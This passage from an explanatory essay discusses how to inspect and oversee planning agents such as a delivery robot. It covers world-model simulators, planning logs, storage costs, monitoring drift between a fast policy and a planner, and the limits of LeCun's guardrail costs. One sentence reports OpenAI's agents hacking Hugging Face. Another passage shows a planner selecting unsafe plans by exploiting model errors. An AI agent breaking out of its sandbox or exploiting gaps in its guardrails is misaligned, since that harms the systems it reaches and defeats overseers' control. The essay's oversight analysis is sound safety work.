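Chung and colleagues thought simulation might not suit tasks such as driving, where the world model would have to predict camera images. Video generators have since made simulation practical for some robots. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the company's Veo video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see. The team ran eight versions of a policy in the adapted model and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

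The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also showed how some failures happened. For example, the simulated robot reached for a banana when the team asked for an unfamiliar pink brush. The team also found unsafe behaviour by adding hazards to the scenes, then reproduced that behaviour on a real robot.

These forecasts mostly predict average success, which is easier to get right than the course of a particular attempt. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares policies running in seven world models with the same policies running in conventional simulators or on a real humanoid robot. In one example, the robot picks up a cloth and drops it, while the world model shows it trying to grasp a basket. Both attempts fail, so a test that only counts successes would treat the forecast as correct. An engineer who relied on the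 forecast might try to fix how the robot chooses its target when the problem is its grip.

On simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurs were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at showing which policies tend to fail at which stage. Zhang and colleagues also chose pairs of similar scenes with sharply different success rates for the same policy, and the models understated the difference in 95.2% of tests. For the delivery robot, a simulation could look equally safe before and after someone moves a cart into the robot's path.

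### Predicting an action without knowing the reason

If a delivery robot always goes left at the junction, an inspector can predict its next turn from its past ones without learning that it accepts a 10% chance of hitting a cart. A planner with a complete record can also be unpredictable. If the robot chooses its action at random, in proportion to how often its eight simulations visited each one, an inspector could read every simulation and still predict the wrong turn three times in eight.

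Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, distinguish predicting a plan from finding it reasonable. In one of their examples, a robot takes a detour because its arm sticks out and might hit a wall. Once it has set off, an observer can tell which way it will go, but the detour looks pointless to someone who doesn't know about the arm. They also point out that an observer can predict a plan while mistaken about its goal, if the same actions achieve both the real goal and the assumed one.

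A record can help forecast an agent's behavior even when people can't get the same information by reading it. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained networks on the written reasoning of a language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. One network forecast how often the model would repeat its answer if asked again, and another how much the answer depended on each part of the question. Both networks were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and both were less accurate without the reasoning in their input.

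The reasoning therefore contained information that its ordinary meaning didn't convey. Similarly, the 87% accuracy for MuZero shows that a trained network can get information from MuZero's rollout, but not that a person could use the rollout equally well. Levy and colleagues' second forecast comes closer to giving a reason because it identifies which parts of the question matter to the answer, but it doesn't show how the model used them.

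The difference between forecasts and reasons matters most when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that an agent's observed choices and their results aren't always enough to predict what it will do in a new setting. This is true even if the agent always chooses the best action according to its world model and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the familiar setting.

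In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In ordinary patients, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 60%. The AI then encounters patients who take a second drug that controls their blood pressure. Two world models fit all the earlier evidence equally well but make different predictions for these patients.

| World model | Predicted success of A | Predicted success of B | Choice |
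|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

Someone who had only watched the AI treat ordinary patients couldn't tell which model it had, so they couldn't predict its choice. An engineer with access to a reactive policy could run it on a simulated patient to see which treatment it picks. With a decision-time planner, the engineer could also read its predicted success rates and question them before anyone took the treatment.

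## What does planning at every decision cost, and can one agent have both designs?

Predictions that an engineer can question before an agent acts take time to compute and space to store. The delivery robot example gives a rough idea of how much time and space they need.

### The price of a record

Suppose the robot makes one decision per second and each call to its network takes 1 millisecond. A search makes one call for the current state and one more for each simulation.

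| Design | Network calls per action | Delay per action | Calls per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy | 1 | 1 ms | 3,600 |
| Search with 50 simulations | 51 | 51 ms | 183,600 |
| Search with 800 simulations | 801 | 0.8 s | 2,883,600 |

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 1.2 metres during the longest search. With a network ten times slower, it would travel 12 metres, and the search would finish long after the next decision was due. Evaluating several positions at once shortens the delay, but the robot still needs the computing power for all 801 calls.

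To estimate storage, suppose a latent state has 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each. Each state in the tree also stores a visit count, mean value, prior and predicted reward for each of the three actions, which adds 48 bytes and brings the total to 4,048 bytes per state. "Top branches" here means the current state plus the most-visited continuation of each action, five steps deep.

| What the engineer keeps | 50 simulations, per hour | 800 simulations, per hour |
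|---|---|---|
| Full trees | 743 MB | 11.7 GB |
| Top branches only | Up to 233 MB | Up to 233 MB |
| Starting states and random seeds | 14.5 MB | 14.5 MB |

The last option also requires the engineer to keep a new copy of the network's weights every time they change. Each copy takes 40 MB for a network with 10 million parameters.

One robot's full trees fit on an ordinary disk, but a hundred robots working ten hours a day would produce nearly 12 terabytes daily. Almost all of this is latent states. Without them, one robot's 800-simulation trees shrink to 138 MB an hour, and if the model is deterministic, an engineer can regenerate any state from the starting point and the actions. Leaving the states out matters more when they are larger. If each state had 360,448 numbers, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, one robot's full trees would take about 4 terabytes an hour.

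Keeping only the top branches is riskier than it appears from the table. At the junction, the best continuation for going left ends in a delivery, so the log would omit the predicted collision. Also saving the worst predicted outcome for each action would add only about 44 MB an hour.

Saving seeds and weights takes the least storage, and an exact rerun recovers everything. Recomputing an hour of 800-simulation searches would take 48 minutes, but an inspector usually wants only a few decisions, which take 0.8 seconds each. However, different hardware can round numbers differently, and a tiny difference may send the search down another branch. The engineer should therefore also save the original visit counts, at 12 bytes per decision, and check that the rerun reproduces them.

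### Does the inspectable design perform worse?

Planning at every decision to get a record would be harder to justify if it also led to worse actions. Alver and Precup proved that their two simple algorithms, the Monte Carlo planner and Dyna-Q, perform equally well once both have learned value-equivalent models. The two also performed equally well in a small grid world.

Alver and Precup then compared neural-network versions, which again differed only in how they planned. The decision-time planner did as well as or better than Dyna-Q, the background planner, in four navigation tasks. They attribute this to the imagined experience that Dyna-Q trains on. Early in training, Dyna-Q's world model is poor, and the false experience it generates can do lasting damage to the value function. The decision-time planner also uses false predictions to choose actions, but it trains its value function only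 on real experience.

The agents trained on grids with one density of lava, then faced rearranged grids with less or more of it. The decision-time planner kept its advantage, doing significantly better at every density tested, because it could use its model to improve on its existing policy in the new grid.

So choosing the inspectable design doesn't have to mean worse decisions. But Alver and Precup chose environments whose models are easy to learn, and their study covers only agents without a separate policy network, which excludes Dreamer. They also didn't compare real-time performance, which matters when the agent's situation changes while it plans, as it does for a cart moving along a corridor but not in a grid world.

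Some agents can use both designs. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a single model that can act directly or plan by scoring sampled actions with its predictions. It plans 32.3 times faster than earlier planners that predict embeddings, and raises success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. If the same speed-up applied to V-JEPA 2-AC, its time per action would fall from 16 seconds to about half a second. The log of an agent with both modes should record whether it planned each action or acted directly.

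### A planner that checks the policy

An agent can combine the designs by having a reactive policy propose an action and a planner approve or veto it. Suppose the robot's policy proposes going left. The planner runs 20 rollouts of that action alone and vetoes it if four or more end in a collision. With five steps per rollout, this takes about 100 network calls.

The record would contain the proposal, its predicted outcomes, the limit and the verdict. It could explain a veto well, but it would be less useful for explaining an approved action, because the planner never evaluated going right and whatever led the policy to propose left is still encoded in its weights. An inspector could confirm only that the route was rated acceptable, not that it was rated best.

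Random variation between rollouts also affects whether the planner accepts a route. If the model gives a 10% chance of collision, the planner will still reject the route 13% of the time. If the model gives a 30% chance, the planner will accept the route 11% of the time. More rollouts would reduce both errors but take longer.

The check can only be as good as the planner's predictions. Zhao found that most planning agents that generate their own target states do not check whether they can reach them, and calls this a safety risk. He trained a separate evaluator to estimate whether targets are feasible and reject those that are not, which significantly improved several kinds of planning agent. An engineer could log these rejections as part of the planning record. In a background planner, the evaluator instead rejects imagined experience during training, so its rejections would appear only in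 a training log.

### Planning only when it matters

The robot could also save time by planning only when a decision looks risky or its policy seems uncertain. If it runs the 800-simulation search for one decision in ten, the average falls from 801 network calls per action to 81. Each search still takes 0.8 seconds, and the robot will often be searching when someone is nearby. It might have to slow down before it starts to search.

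Such an agent leaves a full search tree for some actions and only the policy's probabilities for the rest. Which actions get a tree depends on what triggers planning. A trigger based on the policy's confidence misses mistakes that the policy makes with high confidence. If the policy gives going left a 98% probability, the robot won't plan, even if a search would have found a collision. A trigger based on stakes, such as a person within three metres, avoids this problem but fails if the robot doesn't detect the person.

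A better trigger might use an estimate of how far the agent can trust its own predictions. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun says that future systems should be able to make such estimates. He wants them for curiosity, so that an agent will try actions whose outcomes it can't predict well. A delivery robot near people should instead plan more carefully when it can't predict outcomes well.

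Whatever the trigger, the log should include its value and threshold for every decision. Otherwise an inspector can't tell whether the robot skipped planning because the corridor was clear or because a sensor failed.

### Planning first, then acting from habit

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent with a deliberate mode (Mode-2) and a reactive mode (Mode-1). Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology (2024) describe both. In Mode-2, the agent reasons and plans using its world model and a cost module, which scores how undesirable each predicted state is. In Mode-1, a policy turns the agent's estimate of the current state directly into an action, without using the world model or the cost module. The names follow psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and fast, intuitive thinking (System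 1).

LeCun proposes that the agent first solve a new problem by planning, then train its policy to imitate the results. A person learning to drive goes through something similar. The agent therefore produces its best records for inspection while it is still learning a skill and stops producing them once the skill is routine.

The table shows what would happen to the robot's record as decisions moved to the fast mode, assuming 800 simulations for the rest.

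| Decisions made in the fast mode | Trees per hour | Average network calls per action | Full-tree storage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,600 | 801 | 11.7 GB |
| 50% | 1,800 | 401 | 5.8 GB |
| 90% | 360 | 81 | 1.2 GB |
| 99% | 36 | 9 | 0.1 GB |

The remaining trees would also become less representative, because routine decisions would move to the fast mode first and the trees would mostly cover unfamiliar places. An inspector who read all 36 trees from an hour's work might learn nothing about the junction where the robot turns left fifty times a day.

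Old trees from that junction may no longer explain its behaviour. Suppose the corridor gets busier and the world model's estimate of a collision rises from 10% to 20%. Going left is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so a planner would switch to the safe route, worth 6, at the next decision. The fast policy would keep going left until someone retrained it, because it doesn't use the world model to choose actions.

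### Measuring what the record has lost

The simplest measurement is the share of actions that have a planning record. Engineers should break it down by situation, because a robot that plans 10% of its actions overall might plan every action it takes near people or none of them. They should also track the share over time, because an agent that keeps compiling its plans into a learned policy can stop producing planning records even if nobody changes its program.

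An engineer can check the unrecorded decisions by running the planner on a random sample of them and counting how often it disagrees with the policy. This measure resembles the overturn rate, except that the agent doesn't act on the planner's answer. The searches can show that the policy has drifted from the planner or takes actions whose predicted outcomes break a safety limit.

Some disagreement is inevitable because a search with random outcomes can give different results from the same state. As a baseline, the engineer should measure how often two runs of the planner differ when they start from the same state with different seeds.

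Detecting rare problems takes many checks. Suppose the engineer samples 36 fast decisions an hour and finds no disagreement in 40 hours, or 1,440 checks. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, using the usual 95% upper limit. For a robot that makes nearly all of its 3,600 decisions an hour in the fast mode, that rate would mean about seven disagreements an hour. Sampling more heavily near people would make the checks more useful than sampling purely at random.

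If a planner checks every proposal, the rate of vetoes is worth tracking too. A fall to zero could mean that the policy has learned to propose only acceptable actions, or that the world model has stopped predicting collisions. It is therefore worth testing the planner on proposals that it should veto.

### LeCun's case for explicit constraints

LeCun values planning mainly for control. In a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, he argues that agents should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His agent chooses the action sequence with the lowest total cost, which can be written as

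T(s_n) + Σ G(s_t)

Here T measures how far the final predicted state, s_n, is from the goal. G is the guardrail cost, a fixed term that penalises unsafe states, and the sum covers every predicted state along the way. LeCun says this is identical to model-predictive control, and recommends using reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the value estimate when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

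Planning at every decision lets an engineer change the delivery robot's behavior without retraining it. The penalty for a collision is now 20, and the robot goes left. If the engineer raises the penalty above 30, the expected value of going left falls below 6, and the robot goes right at its next decision. The engineer can also read the new penalty in the program. With a reactive policy, the same change would have no effect until more training had changed the weights, and even then someone would have to test whether the policy had adjusted to the new penalty in every situation.

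A planner can also become more cautious without a change in its costs. LeCun suggests that agents plan for either the average outcome or the worst one. If the robot plans for the average outcome, it goes left, which is worth 7.0 on average. If it plans for the worst outcome, it goes right, because the worst outcome is −20 on the left and 6 on the right. A record should include which rule the planner used.

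LeCun repeated the argument in an April 2026 lecture, saying that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions and that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). AMI Labs likewise promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails" and aims to use them in industrial control, robotics and healthcare.

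LeCun also thinks recent incidents were preventable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). This is an argument for better engineering, but it doesn't particularly favour planners, because a secure sandbox would contain a reactive policy just as well.

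The fast mode, Mode-1, is a more serious problem for LeCun's case because it doesn't use the cost module to choose actions, so the guardrails have no direct effect on it. The policy may have learned to imitate plans that respected the guardrails, but its safety would then depend on training, which LeCun wants to avoid. If the engineer raises the cost module's penalty for a collision, only the decisions that the robot still plans will change. Checking every fast action would restore the guardrail but would require extra network calls.

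### Constraints on predictions

Even in the deliberate mode, a guardrail applies only to what the world model predicts. If the model doesn't predict that a person will step out of a doorway, the guardrail cost for that trip is zero. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that world models often leave out safety constraints and the assumptions behind them. Her example is a self-driving car that engineers have tested only in certain conditions. If visibility drops, the car has to predict the traffic, recognise that the tests no longer apply, and work out what that means for safety. Zou treats accurate prediction and justified confidence in safety as different goals, though she doesn't think research on world models is misguided.

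Planning can make the model's mistakes more dangerous, because the planner searches for plans that the model predicts will do well. Suppose 100 candidate plans are unsafe but faster than any safe one, and the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly predicting that each is safe. The planner will choose an unsafe plan if the model makes this mistake even once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors aren't independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but a check that catches 99% of unsafe plans may still fail often.

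LeCun's proposal addresses uncertainty by adding variables that let the model represent several futures for the same action instead of averaging them (Dawid and LeCun, 2023, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*). The robot could then predict both a delivery and a collision, and apply the guardrail to each. This would help with risks the model has learned about, but the robot still couldn't plan for a future that its model leaves out.

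The guardrails may also be less fixed than they seem. Dawid and LeCun divide the cost module into a hard-wired part, which nobody can retrain, and a trainable critic, which estimates later costs. The agent therefore relies on the critic to account for any danger after the last predicted state. All the modules are also differentiable, so training can adjust them together. Careless joint training may blur the line between the module that predicts and the module that chooses, and may make the predictions less useful for explaining the agent's choices.

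The predictions may also be unreadable. LeCun told Manyika that an agent should search in an abstract space of representations, not in language, and that these representations should leave out details the agent can't predict. This makes prediction easier, but it could also leave out a child's sudden movement, which is hard to predict and matters to a safety inspector. An inspector who opened the log would find a list of numbers and a guardrail cost of zero, with no easy way to tell whether the corridor was empty or the child was missing from the representation.

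LeCun's proposed design for hierarchical agents could make part of the record easier to follow. In his example, an agent travelling from New York to Paris first plans how to reach the airport, then how to find a taxi, then how to get down to the street. Each predicted state at one level becomes a goal for the level below, and every level has guardrails. If a log linked the levels, a reader could see that the agent was going downstairs to get a taxi to the airport, provided that someone could translate the abstract states into those words.

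A guardrail over abstract states also needs a way to translate them. To penalise getting too close to a person, the program has to detect from an embedding whether a person is there, probably with a learned classifier. That classifier can be wrong even if the rule is immutable. An engineer can test the classifier by having people walk through the corridor, then comparing the guardrail's penalties for the states the robot predicted with those for the states it later observed.
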